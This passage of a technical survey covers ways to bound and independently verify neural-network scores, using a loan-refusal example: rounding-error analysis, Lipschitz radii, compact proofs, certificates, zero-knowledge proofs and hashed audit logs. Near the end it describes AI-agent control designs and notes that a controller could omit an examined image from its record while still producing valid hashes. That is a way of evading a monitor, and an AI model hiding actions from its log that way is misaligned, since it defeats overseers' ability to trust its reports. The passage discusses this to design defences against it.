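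People often skip this precaution or use a weaker one. Yao and colleagues ignore the errors made in computing their bounds. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) presents numoracle, a program that checks GPU software's output against computed error limits. It evaluates the limits in 64-bit arithmetic and enlarges each one by about 0.003%, plus a tiny fraction of the value itself, to cover the errors of that evaluation. Shi tested this allowance against 100-digit arithmetic on sampled inputs but did not prove that it always suffices. The errors made in computing bounds are tiny and would matter only for a score almost exactly on its threshold.

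### Sums in 16-bit formats

Large models usually store their numbers in shorter formats to save memory and time. One of these, bfloat16, uses 16 bits but keeps only eight significant binary digits, so its unit roundoff u is 2⁻⁸. If the hardware also adds up n = 4,096 products in bfloat16, nu is 16 and the bound does not apply.

Rounding can also make the sum itself badly wrong. Suppose the hardware adds 4,096 ones from left to right in bfloat16. The total is correct up to 256. The next sum, 257, needs nine binary digits, so the hardware rounds it back to 256. The same thing happens with every later 1, so the final answer is 256 instead of 4,096.

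Other formulas remain valid when nu is above 1, but they give very loose bounds. For sums of positive products, *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the logarithm of the ratio between the exact and the computed sum is at most nu/(1 − u). In this example, that bound allows the exact sum to be as much as about nine million times the computed one. Shi's program uses a factor of eⁿᵘ, which is also finite for every n, and warns the user when nu reaches 1.

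The usual remedy is to keep the inputs in bfloat16 but accumulate the sum in 32-bit arithmetic. The product of two eight-digit binary numbers has at most sixteen digits, which fit into the 24 digits of the 32-bit format, so the multiplications cause no error. The additions have a unit roundoff of 2⁻²⁴, which brings the bound back to 0.000244 times the sum of the absolute products. If the hardware then stores the result in bfloat16, this adds a rounding error of up to 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, of the result. For the logit of 1.0 with absolute products totalling 10, the additions contribute up to 0.0024 and the storage up to 0.0039. The exact logit therefore lies between 0.993 and 1.007, and the refusal still stands.

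This calculation assumes that the hardware rounds each addition to the nearest number, and some chips don't. Tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, may cut off the extra digits instead. Shi found a bias toward zero on both GPUs tested and fitted a model in which each cut can lose twice as much as a correct rounding. For 4,096 products, Shi's formula gives about 0.00055 times the sum of the absolute products on one GPU and 0.00061 on the other, more than twice the textbook value. A lender that applied the textbook formula to such a chip would publish a bound without a valid proof. Shi's larger bounds are safer, but they rest on tests of the two chips, not on a manufacturer's specification.

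### Probabilistic rounding bounds

In the worst case, every rounding error pushes the sum in the same direction by the largest possible amount. In practice, positive and negative errors partly cancel, much as someone who takes n steps at random, forward or back, typically ends up only about √n steps from the start. James Wilkinson, a pioneer of rounding-error analysis, expected errors to grow like √n·u instead of nu, and Ipsen and Zhou confirm this with a theorem. If the rounding errors behave like suitable random variables with mean zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total error is at most about

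√(2 ln(2/δ)) · √n · u · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

Even for a failure probability δ of 10⁻¹⁶, the first factor is only 8.7. For 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 0.000033 times the sum of the absolute products, or a seventh of the worst-case bound. For a million products, it is more than a hundred times smaller than the worst-case bound. For fewer than about 80 products, the worst-case bound is smaller.

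Rounding is deterministic, so adding the same inputs in the same order on the same hardware gives the same errors every time. As Shi stresses, the probability attached to the bound therefore describes the model of rounding, not how often the bound fails in repeated runs.

The model also needs a condition on how the errors relate to each other. Ipsen and Zhou prove one theorem for independent errors and another that doesn't require independence. As stated, the second theorem assumes only that each error has mean zero, which can't be enough. If a single coin toss set every error to u or every error to −u, each error would have mean zero, but the total would grow like nu. The proof uses the stronger condition that each error has mean zero given the earlier errors. This condition is weaker than independence but rules out the coin toss.

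Real calculations can violate both conditions. In Ipsen and Zhou's experiments, the bound for independent errors stopped being an upper bound for very long vectors of non-negative numbers. The bfloat16 sum of ones is an extreme case, since every rounding after 256 loses exactly 1. Shi gives another example, which multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ and adds the results. In bfloat16, the multiplier rounds up by 2⁻⁹, and the same error enters the sum 4,096 times, for a total of exactly 8. A formula that treats these errors as independent gives a limit of 1.42. Shi's program tracks which errors share an origin and gives a limit of 17.1.

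Rounding errors grow more slowly when the inputs are centred on zero. *Statistical Rounding Error Analysis for Random Matrix Computations* (2024) finds that for random inputs, the variance of the rounding error in a sum of n products grows like n³ if the inputs have a non-zero mean, but like n² if the mean is zero. The typical error therefore grows like n√n in the first case and like n in the second. The sum of the absolute products also grows like n, so with centred inputs the typical error stays a constant fraction of that sum as n increases.

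Shi's program uses probabilistic limits by default, and a lender can't present these as an enclosure. It also has a fixed-input mode that uses worst-case limits throughout and doesn't assume that errors average out. In the main tests, the default mode raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct software on each GPU. This is good evidence that the model suits those programs, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds for a new input.

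### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A similar kind of formula limits how far a score can move when the inputs change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an applicant's data x give a score above the threshold τ, with margin m = f(x) − τ. For any other data x′ closer to x than m/L,

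f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · ‖x − x′‖ > f(x) − m = τ,

so the decision stays the same. The distance m/L is the certified radius. When a model chooses between several options, the same argument applies to the difference between two logits. If each logit has Lipschitz constant L, their difference has a constant of at most 2L, and the radius is m/(2L).

The usual way to find a Lipschitz constant for a network is to multiply the norms of its layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1.

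For a debt of 0.6 and an income of 0.3, the two-input network from the first section has a logit of 1.0. The threshold is 0.847, so the margin is 0.153. The first layer has weights 2 and −1 for one unit and −1 and 1 for the other, with a norm of 2.62. The second layer has weights 3 and −2, with a norm of √13, or 3.61. The product of the norms is 9.44, which gives a certified radius of 0.153/9.44 = 0.016. If the debt is uncertain by 0.01, the refusal is guaranteed not to change. If it is uncertain by 0.03, as in the earlier example, the certificate does not show whether the refusal could change.

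The true distance to the threshold is 0.023. Near this applicant, the second unit is off and the logit is 6·debt − 3·income − 1.7, which changes by at most 6.71 per unit of distance. The constant of 9.44 is larger because it must hold for every applicant, including those for whom both units are on. For those applicants, the logit can change by 9.43 per unit of distance, so the constant is almost exact for the network as a whole but larger than necessary for this applicant. A verifier could get a bound closer to the true distance by finding a constant that needs to hold only near the applicant.

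Deep networks lose much more, because the product of norms is accurate only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each norm is 10 and the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If the product overstates the stretching by a factor of only 2 per layer, the certified radius is about a million times too small after twenty layers. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the vectors they mix can be arbitrarily far apart, so the lender would first have to limit the range of the inputs.

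### Compact proofs of accuracy

A certified radius concerns one applicant. If a model has finitely many possible inputs, a developer can prove its overall accuracy by running it on all of them, but there are usually far too many. Researchers working on compact proofs try to shorten the proof with mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

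In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a theorem that this number never exceeds the model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives an analytic lower bound on that model's accuracy.

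The models had all learned much the same method. Their single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Without using this structure, a proof has to test all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Shorter "sub-cubic" proofs bound parts of the model separately, which avoids checking every group of three numbers.

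| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a standard low-rank approximation of the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than testing every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Reducing the computation by a further factor of 16 weakens the bound by another 25 points.

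The averaging trick deals with a version of the dependency problem. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + z, y lies in [0, 1] and z lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Bounding f and g separately gives 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest at y = 1. The trick moves the average of g over z, which is −y, from g into f. The two terms become y − y = 0 and z, and bounding them separately gives −0.1, which is exact. This change alone doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove with the same amount of computation.

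The last row of the table concerns the direct path, a connection that bypasses the attention head and has almost no effect on the models' answers. Approximating it crudely still makes the bound useless, because the proof must assume that the omitted part does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call the general problem compounding noise. When they approximated three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The product of layer norms is loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. That would make the bounds more useful for large models but give up certainty, as probabilistic rounding bounds do.

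Two later papers extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that each unit in the ReLU layer acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The curve's slope is never above 2, so a rectangle of width w whose height matches the curve at its midpoint is off by at most w²/2. By adding up these errors, they bounded the layer's output in time proportional to its number of weights, without trying every pair of inputs.

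Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 pairs. Their proof runs three times as fast as a test of every pair, and it guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound. The bound holds even if the explanation used to compute it is wrong, because a wrong explanation can only lower the proved accuracy. Even an untrusted party could therefore supply the explanation as a certificate. Wu and colleagues leave out floating-point error, so their program would need outward rounding to give a strict guarantee. Gross and colleagues do account for the difference between floating-point and real numbers.

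More recent work treats compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's internal values at many layers using one shared list of features. The proof compares the model with this description layer by layer. If the error before a layer is ε and the layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error after it is at most Kε plus any error added by the description of that layer.

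Researchers tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within single layers but useless for the whole model. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training made each unit depend more on one dominant feature. That feature's average share rose from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's error rose by about 20%. The penalty reduces one source of error in the proof, but no compact proof yet gives a useful accuracy bound for a practical language model.

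### Bounds from incomplete data

All these proofs of accuracy concern tasks with a known right answer for every input. A lender lacks that answer for the applicants it refused, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. From the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to derive bounds from data with such gaps. He called it partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range instead of a single value.

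Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants, and 10% of those default. Let q be the unknown share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The default rate among all applicants is then

0.7 · 0.10 + 0.3 · q = 0.07 + 0.3q.

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the rate lies between 7% and 37%. No method can narrow this range without further assumptions, because every value in it fits the data. Its width equals the share of missing outcomes, 30 percentage points, and would be the same with ten times as many borrowers. A regulator can therefore tell that the rate is below 40%, but not whether it is below 20%.

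The 10% may be an estimate from a sample. If its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 11%, the range widens to between 6.3% and 37.7% and is no longer certain to contain the true rate.

Comparing groups is harder still. Suppose the lender approves 80% of one group, of whom 8% default, and 60% of another, of whom 12% default. If the lender approved every applicant, the default rate would be between 6.4% and 26.4% in the first group and between 7.2% and 47.2% in the second. Because these ranges overlap, the data don't show which group would have the higher default rate, even though approved borrowers in the second group default more often.

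An added assumption can narrow the range considerably:

| Assumption about refused applicants | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% |
| They would default at least as often as approved ones | 10% to 37% |
| The same, and no more than 40% of them would default | 10% to 19% |
| They would default exactly as often as approved ones | 10% |

The assumption in the second row is plausible if the lender refuses people because its model predicts a higher risk. It could be false if loan officers turned away good applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The 40% limit needs its own evidence, such as records from another lender that accepted similar people, and a critic can ask how similar they were. The last row gives a single number, but it implies that the lender's model can't tell good applicants from bad ones. Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but less credible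 conclusions, a trade-off Manski describes as a law of decreasing credibility.

The lender could instead collect some of the missing data. Suppose it approves 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and 60 of them default. A 95% confidence interval for q then runs from about 24% to 36%, which puts the overall default rate between 14% and 18% if the 70% and the 10% are exact. This range is much narrower than the original one and needs no assumption about how refused applicants compare with approved ones. However, it holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty, and the lender bears the losses on the 60 loans.

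## What a third party needs to recompute a bound

Suppose the lender publishes an enclosure of an applicant's score, [0.731, 0.732]. A reviewer can confirm it by repeating the calculation, or by checking a certificate if the lender supplies one. Either way, the reviewer has to know exactly what the lender calculated.

### What the lender has to disclose

| Item | Example for the loan | What happens without it |
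|---|---|---|
| Weights and formula | The two-layer network and its constants | The reviewer can't compute a useful bound for this model |
| Input | Debt 0.6, income 0.3 | The reviewer can only bound the score over all possible applicants, which rarely settles a case |
| Preprocessing | Yearly income divided by 100,000 | The reviewer may bound the score of a different input |
| Property claimed | "The exact score lies in [0.731, 0.732]" | The reviewer doesn't know what the interval should contain |
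| Number format | Weights stored as 32-bit numbers | The reviewer may test a slightly different model |
| Rounding rules | Lower endpoints down, upper endpoints up | The reviewer can't tell whether the endpoints are limits or estimates |
| Method and version | IBP, the library's version, any time limit | The reviewer can compute another enclosure, but perhaps not one as narrow |

A third party needs the exact preprocessing steps, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 a year and the lender divides this by 100,000 to get 0.3. A reviewer who divides by 80,000 gets 0.375, and the same network gives a score of 0.685 for that input, below the threshold of 0.70. Both parties could publish sound enclosures, but one would support a refusal and the other an approval.

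The number format affects the weights themselves. One unit of the network adds the constant 0.1, which bfloat16 stores as 0.10009765625. If the lender publishes its weights as rounded decimals, the reviewer may load a model that differs slightly from the one that made the decision. Publishing the stored binary values avoids this.

The rounding rules and the method matter less than the other five items. The exact score lies in every sound enclosure, so the reviewer can use another method and still test the lender's claim. The other five items define the quantity, so the reviewer needs all of them whichever method they use. Jülich's certificate has fields for most of them.

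The lender should also fix these items before it decides. Otherwise it could try several versions of the preprocessing and disclose whichever supports the refusal. It can commit to a file without revealing it by publishing the file's hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the contents. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the lender can't substitute another file later.

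A plain hash doesn't hide short data. If debt and income are each a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, there are only 10,201 possible pairs, and anyone could hash them all and look for a match. The lender therefore has to add a long random number to the applicant's data before hashing it.

### Secret weights

Many lenders would refuse to publish their weights, but they could show them only to an auditor whom both sides trust. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such an arrangement, called AuditAI. An auditor lists specifications, for example that a face classifier must stay more than 95% accurate when the face turns by up to a certain angle. The designer hands over the trained model, and the auditor tests it against the specifications with a variant of interval bound propagation. If the model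 fails, it goes back to the designer. Otherwise it goes into use with a sheet listing the range of conditions the auditor verified.

Two details weaken this as evidence for outsiders. First, to get useful bounds, Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the classifier together with an image-generating model, which they acknowledge ties the verifier more closely to the designer. Second, each proof covers small changes to one training image, but the sheet's ranges are the average limits over all of these images, widened by a standard deviation. A new image can therefore fall inside a published range although no proof covers it.

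A zero-knowledge proof could keep the weights secret even from the auditor. The lender would publish a hash of the weights in advance and later prove a statement such as "I know weights with this hash for which the agreed program, run on this applicant's data, returns a lower limit of at least 0.70". Without the hash, the lender could use weights made up for the proof. The auditor also has to inspect the agreed program, because a proof that an unsound program ran correctly doesn't establish a bound.

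*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents in which the agent can run approved code and submit a proof of correct execution. A separate service checks the proof against the registered hash of the audited code. The proof can be a zero-knowledge proof or a signed statement from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. The signed statement usually takes far less computation to produce, but the reviewer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

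Zero-knowledge systems typically do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they need many steps to reproduce one floating-point rounding. Proving in zero knowledge that a certificate passes its check may therefore take less computation than proving that a whole search ran correctly.

Published enclosures can also leak the weights. Near this applicant, the network's logit is 6·debt − 3·income − 1.7. Anyone with very narrow enclosures for three nearby applicants can usually solve for the three numbers in that formula. A proof that shows only which side of the threshold a score is on reveals much less.

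### Bitwise agreement and containment

Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, consider bitwise reproduction valuable for finding bugs and for contracts that name a reference result. Some projects go further and require the program to return the exact answer, correctly rounded. This requirement determines a unique result, but for most calculations nobody knows an efficient way to compute it.

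Interval results need a different test. In the earlier 32-bit example, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two different orders gave [0, 8] and [1, 1]. A reviewer who compared endpoints would report a mismatch, even though both intervals contain the exact answer, 1.

The reviewer should therefore compare the intervals as sets. Suppose the lender has published [0.731, 0.732] and the reviewer's own calculation is sound:

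| Reviewer's enclosure | Relation to the lender's | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| [0.7310, 0.7311] | Inside it | The lender's enclosure is correct, and so is the refusal |
| [0.72, 0.74] | Contains it | The refusal is correct, but the lender's narrower limits remain unconfirmed |
| [0.7305, 0.7315] | Partial overlap | The refusal is correct, and if the lender's enclosure is sound too, the score lies in [0.7310, 0.7315] |
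| [0.733, 0.735] | No overlap | The lender's enclosure is false or encloses a different quantity |

Overlap alone is weak evidence, because the interval [0, 1] overlaps every enclosure of a score, including false ones. A reviewer who compares two point values cannot test containment and must choose a tolerance instead, as systems for checking outsourced runs do.

Intersecting two sound enclosures of the same quantity can also give a tighter enclosure than either one. Revol and Théveny add [−2⁻⁵³, 2⁻⁵²], [−1, 2⁻⁵²] and [1, 2] in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the first two intervals first gives [−2⁻⁵², 2 + 2⁻⁵¹], which is too wide on the left. Adding the last two first gives [−2⁻⁵³, 2 + 2⁻⁵⁰], which is too wide on the right. The intersection is [−2⁻⁵³, 2 + 2⁻⁵¹], the exact range. They warn that this is rare. In the 32-bit example, [1, 1] lies inside [0, 8], so the intersection is just [1, 1].

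### What IEEE 1788 fixes and leaves open

The interval standard, IEEE 1788-2015, requires the narrowest possible interval for most operations. Two compliant libraries that perform these operations on the same inputs, in the same format and order, must therefore return the same endpoints.

The standard doesn't fix the order of additions. Every addition behind [0, 8] and [1, 1] returned the narrowest possible interval, so two compliant programs can return intervals that differ this much. The standard also allows different number formats, and a lender using 64-bit arithmetic will usually get narrower intervals than a reviewer using 32-bit.

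As Revol explains, the standard recommends, but does not require, that libraries compute the dot product of two vectors of ordinary numbers as if in exact arithmetic and round only at the end. The result would then not depend on the order of the additions. The recommendation doesn't cover vectors of intervals, which a network's later layers produce.

The standard's structure allows some freedom. A common core defines what every interval system must do, and separate "flavors" add rules for cases where mathematicians disagree, such as intervals without an upper end. IEEE's *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic* (2014) distinguishes a "valid" result, which encloses the exact one, from a "tightest" result. The draft's core requires only validity, so a flavor that includes the whole real line as an interval could permit it as the result of every computation. The only flavor in the published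 standard, based on set theory, is much stricter.

IEEE notes that its interval arithmetic standard doesn't prescribe functions in any programming language or require hardware support. It says programs written to the simplified 2017 version will produce "identical output within round off" when run under the full standard. A reviewer should therefore compare intervals by containment even when both parties use compliant software.

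The reviewer can also ask for the decoration, a label that the standard attaches to each interval to record whether the formula was defined and continuous over the whole input. Suppose a scoring formula takes the square root of an applicant's monthly surplus, which lies in [−1, 4]. The standard ignores the negative part, where the root doesn't exist, and returns [0, 2]. If the lender publishes only these endpoints, the reviewer gets no warning that the formula has no value for some of the permitted inputs.

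### Interval arithmetic on parallel machines

Revol and Théveny show that parallel hardware and ordinary software can break the inclusion property, which guarantees that a computed interval contains the exact result. A third party who recomputes a bound and gets different endpoints therefore can't assume the difference is harmless.

The most direct cause is a lost rounding mode. To enclose a quotient, a program performs the same division twice, rounding down for the lower limit and up for the upper limit. A compiler may treat the two divisions as identical and save time by copying the lower limit to the upper one, which undoes the outward rounding. Revol and Théveny cite a bug report about this behaviour in GCC, a widely used compiler.

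Libraries and programming systems cause similar problems. In 2013, the specification of OpenCL, a system for programming graphics processors, required support only for rounding to nearest for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Other systems didn't document whether a change of rounding mode applied to every thread, or parallel stream of instructions. On some processors, switching modes also slowed a calculation by a factor of 10 to 100, which tempted developers to avoid it. Software has changed since then, so a reviewer should test these points on the system in use.

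Even a library that obeys the rounding mode can give a false bound. Some fast methods for multiplying matrices, such as Strassen's, subtract intermediate results that would need to be rounded in the opposite direction for the bound to hold.

The order of operations can also invalidate a bound. One of Rump's algorithms for multiplying interval matrices bounds the rounding error of a product by computing a second product from the absolute values. His theorem assumes that the computer adds the terms of both products in the same order. Revol and Théveny knew of no standard library that guaranteed this, and parallel threads make a matching order unlikely. A reviewer could therefore run the lender's correct source code on another machine and get an interval that the theorem doesn't prove correct.

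They mainly advise using an analytic rounding bound that doesn't depend on the rounding mode. Replacing the unit roundoff u with 2u makes the formula valid for every IEEE rounding mode. For the earlier dot product of 4,096 terms, this doubles the limit from 0.000244 to 0.000488 times the sum of the absolute products. The logit of 1.0 then has an error of at most 0.005, so it stays well above the threshold of 0.847. The doubled limit doesn't cover the GPU tensor cores discussed earlier, for which Shi's fitted limits are even larger.

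Parallel searches can also vary between runs. When several threads split intervals and discard those that can no longer affect the result, the order in which they finish can change which intervals they examine next. With a time limit, a branch-and-bound verifier could therefore decide an applicant's case in one run and leave it undecided in another, though both results would be sound.

### Checking a certificate

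Rerunning the calculation makes sense when it is short, as with interval bound propagation. A branch-and-bound search may take hours, and the verifier that runs it is a large program that could contain bugs. With a certificate, the reviewer can check the result without repeating the search or trusting the verifier.

Some certificates are very simple. α-CROWN's bounds are sound for any slopes from 0 to 1, so the lender can publish the slopes, and the reviewer can insert them into the formula to compute the bound without any search.

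For branch and bound, the certificate has to show that every final case is impossible. Consider the fraud network again, y = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and suppose the lender claims that y can't reach 1.2. To prove this, the verifier assumes y ≥ 1.2 and looks for a contradiction. When both ReLUs are on, the network consists of three equations:

x₁ − x₂ − h₁ = 0, x₁ + x₂ − 1 − h₂ = 0, h₁ + h₂ − y = 0.

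The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). The reviewer multiplies each equation by its number, adds them up, and inserts the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.2:

(x₁ − x₂ − h₁) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1 − h₂) + (h₁ + h₂ − y) = 2x₁ − 1 − y

2x₁ − 1 − y ≤ 2·1 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

The left side of the first line must be 0, but the second line shows that it is negative, so no ratings can produce this case.

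The general rule is a version of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. Write the equations as Av = 0, with limits lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ on each variable, and treat any constant as a variable whose two limits are equal. Multiplying the equations by a list of numbers w and adding them gives c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. If

(sum of cᵢuᵢ over positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over negative cᵢ) < 0,

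the system has no solution. The lemma also guarantees that a suitable w exists whenever the system has no solution. Finding w requires a linear-programming algorithm, but checking it takes only multiplications and additions.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding during the search had produced (1, 0.999, 1), the total would be at most −0.199, which is still a contradiction. A badly wrong list, such as (1, 0, 1), gives a limit of 0.8, which proves nothing. The reviewer can do the whole check in exact fractions, since every floating-point weight is a fraction. Rounding errors in the lender's search can then make a certificate fail, but they can't cause the reviewer to accept a false one.

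*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how such certificates were built into Marabou, a neural network verifier. The complete proof is a tree in which each branching point splits on whether one ReLU is on or off, and each final case has a list of multipliers or a pair of contradictory limits. The reviewer's program, a proof checker, confirms that every split covers both possibilities and that every final case is impossible. It must also build the equations from the weights the lender committed to, because a valid certificate for another network proves nothing about the lender's.

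In tests on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Isac and colleagues produced proofs in almost all cases. Recording the proofs slowed verification by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem. The method covers ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces, but not smooth ones such as the logistic function. The lender can avoid this limit by stating its credit model's threshold as a logit, because the logistic function is the model's last step and preserves the order of scores. This doesn't work for a transformer, which applies softmax in every attention layer.

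Proofs can still become extremely large, because verifiers record intermediate results, called lemmas, as well as the many final cases. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input, and the verifier may store this limit along with a proof of it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that removes the lemmas that no final case depends on. A positive coefficient uses only a variable's upper limit and a negative one only its lower limit, so the program can work backwards from each contradiction and keep only the lemmas behind those limits. In the fraud example, the proof uses the upper limit of x₁ and the lower limit of y, so the program could remove a lemma about x₂.

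Their best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Even a proof made 80% smaller may still be too large for a reviewer to store. *PICID* (2025) uses the same kind of proof to speed up the search by learning from the contradictions found so far.

### Verified checkers and certifiers

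The reviewer still has to trust the proof checker. It is much simpler than a verifier, and different people can write their own, but it could contain a mistake. Formal verification reduces this risk by having a programmer write a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates, and a proof assistant examine every step.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began this work for Marabou's proofs, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) extended it using Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The later paper proves a version of Farkas' lemma for polynomials, shows that an accepted certificate rules out any solution of the equations, and then shows that the original question about the network has no solution either. The last step matters because a checker could do the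 algebra correctly but translate the network into the wrong equations. The paper also provides a procedure that converts Marabou's certificates into the form the theorem needs.

Programmers can also verify a program that computes a bound directly, such as a robustness certifier that divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. This calculation can go wrong if the program finds a layer's norm by power iteration, a common method that approaches the norm from below. A program that stops early gets a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. For the first layer of the two-input credit network, a single step from the vector (1, 0) gives 2.24 instead of 2.62. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is always at least as large as the norm. Here it is 2.65, which gives the applicant a certified radius of 0.016, the same to three decimals as the correct norm does.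 A formal proof would have to show that the program always uses such an upper limit and rounds it up.

Even a verified checker or certifier proves a statement only about the formula it receives. If that formula uses exact real numbers, as Marabou's equations do, the reviewer needs a separate bound on the rounding error to draw conclusions about the score the lender's computer printed.

### Hashes and signatures

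Hashes and signatures establish who supplied which data and whether anyone has changed it, but they don't prove that a bound is correct. If the lender publishes the hash of a false enclosure, the reviewer can confirm only that the enclosure hasn't changed since.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an AI agent must collect signed statements from separate authorities before it may take a risky action. A service gives each request a random identifier, and every authority includes that identifier and an expiry time in what it signs. The service checks the signatures, the identifier, the expiry times and whether any statement is missing, then applies a fixed rule, refusing the request by default.

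In the loan example, a credit bureau would sign the applicant's debt together with the application's identifier. The lender couldn't alter the figure, reuse another applicant's report or rely on an expired one. But Salfeld-Nebgen stresses that a valid signature shows only that the authority made the statement, and the statement may be false. If the bureau recorded a debt of 0.60 when the true figure was 0.57, every signature and enclosure would pass verification, and the lender would refuse a loan that its own rule should have approved.

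The same design keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash that depends on the earlier entries. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. A lender with the only copy could still change an entry and recompute the later hashes, so someone else should regularly record the latest hash.

### ActiveEvidence

*ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines enclosures, hashes and an independent verifier in one system. An AI agent answers questions about a set of images, and examining each image takes time and computing power. A controller decides which images to acquire. It scores each choice by adding the estimated values of the individual images to terms for how pairs of images interact. The pair terms take a lot of computation.

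Each pair term has the form g + r·tanh(h), where g and r take little computation, r is never negative, and h takes a lot of computation. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the term lies in [g − r, g + r] whatever h is. Suppose the leading choice has a score of 0.60, and a rival has a known part of 0.45 and one pair term with g = 0.05 and r = 0.08. The rival's score lies in [0.42, 0.58], so it can't overtake the leader, and the controller doesn't have to compute h.

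The controller stops when no other choice could score higher than the current best by more than a set tolerance. It used 19.6 pair terms per decision on average instead of 191.4, and obtained a certificate for 98.8% of decisions. Its choice matched the full calculation's in 99.2% of the decisions Hu and colleagues replayed. When the tolerance is positive, a certified choice can occasionally differ from the full calculation's, because another choice may score higher by up to that tolerance.

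Before acting, the controller records hashes of its model, the available choices, their scores, the selected action and the previous record. A separately written verifier then checks three properties:

- **Consistency:** the action follows from the fixed controller's rules and scores.
- **Completeness:** the record omits nothing that happened after a trusted starting point.
- **Agreement with receipts:** the record matches the receipts of a monitor that handles every image request.

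Hu and colleagues state that hashes produced by the controller show only that a record is consistent. A controller could examine an extra image, leave it out of the record and compute valid hashes of the shortened version. To catch this, the monitor sits between the controller and the images, keeps its own receipts and stores a commitment to the finished record elsewhere. The reviewer therefore has to trust the monitor, the meter that measures costs and the place that stores the commitment.

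The lender's hashes would have the same gap. It could run the model on five versions of an applicant's data, keep the run with the highest score and hash only that one. The enclosure, the certificate and the hash could all be valid, and only a separate gateway that logged every run would reveal the other four runs.

The verifier also makes mistakes. In one test, it missed about 66 of 2,000 deliberate alterations to finished records, a detection rate of 96.7%. In another, it detected 97.3% of planted violations, such as access to hidden answers, and raised false alarms on 1.2% of clean records. Some of the replay results are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report identical records in 98.5% of repeated runs but the same actions in only 97.2%, although identical records must contain the same actions.

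Even a perfect verifier would confirm only that the controller followed its own scores, and the highest-scoring image can be useless for answering the question. Hu and colleagues measure usefulness separately, using correct answers, which they add only after freezing the record. On 128 test cases, the system reached a task score of 0.842, compared with 0.828 for the best competing method that acquired images.

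## Error bounds as a test of outsourced model runs

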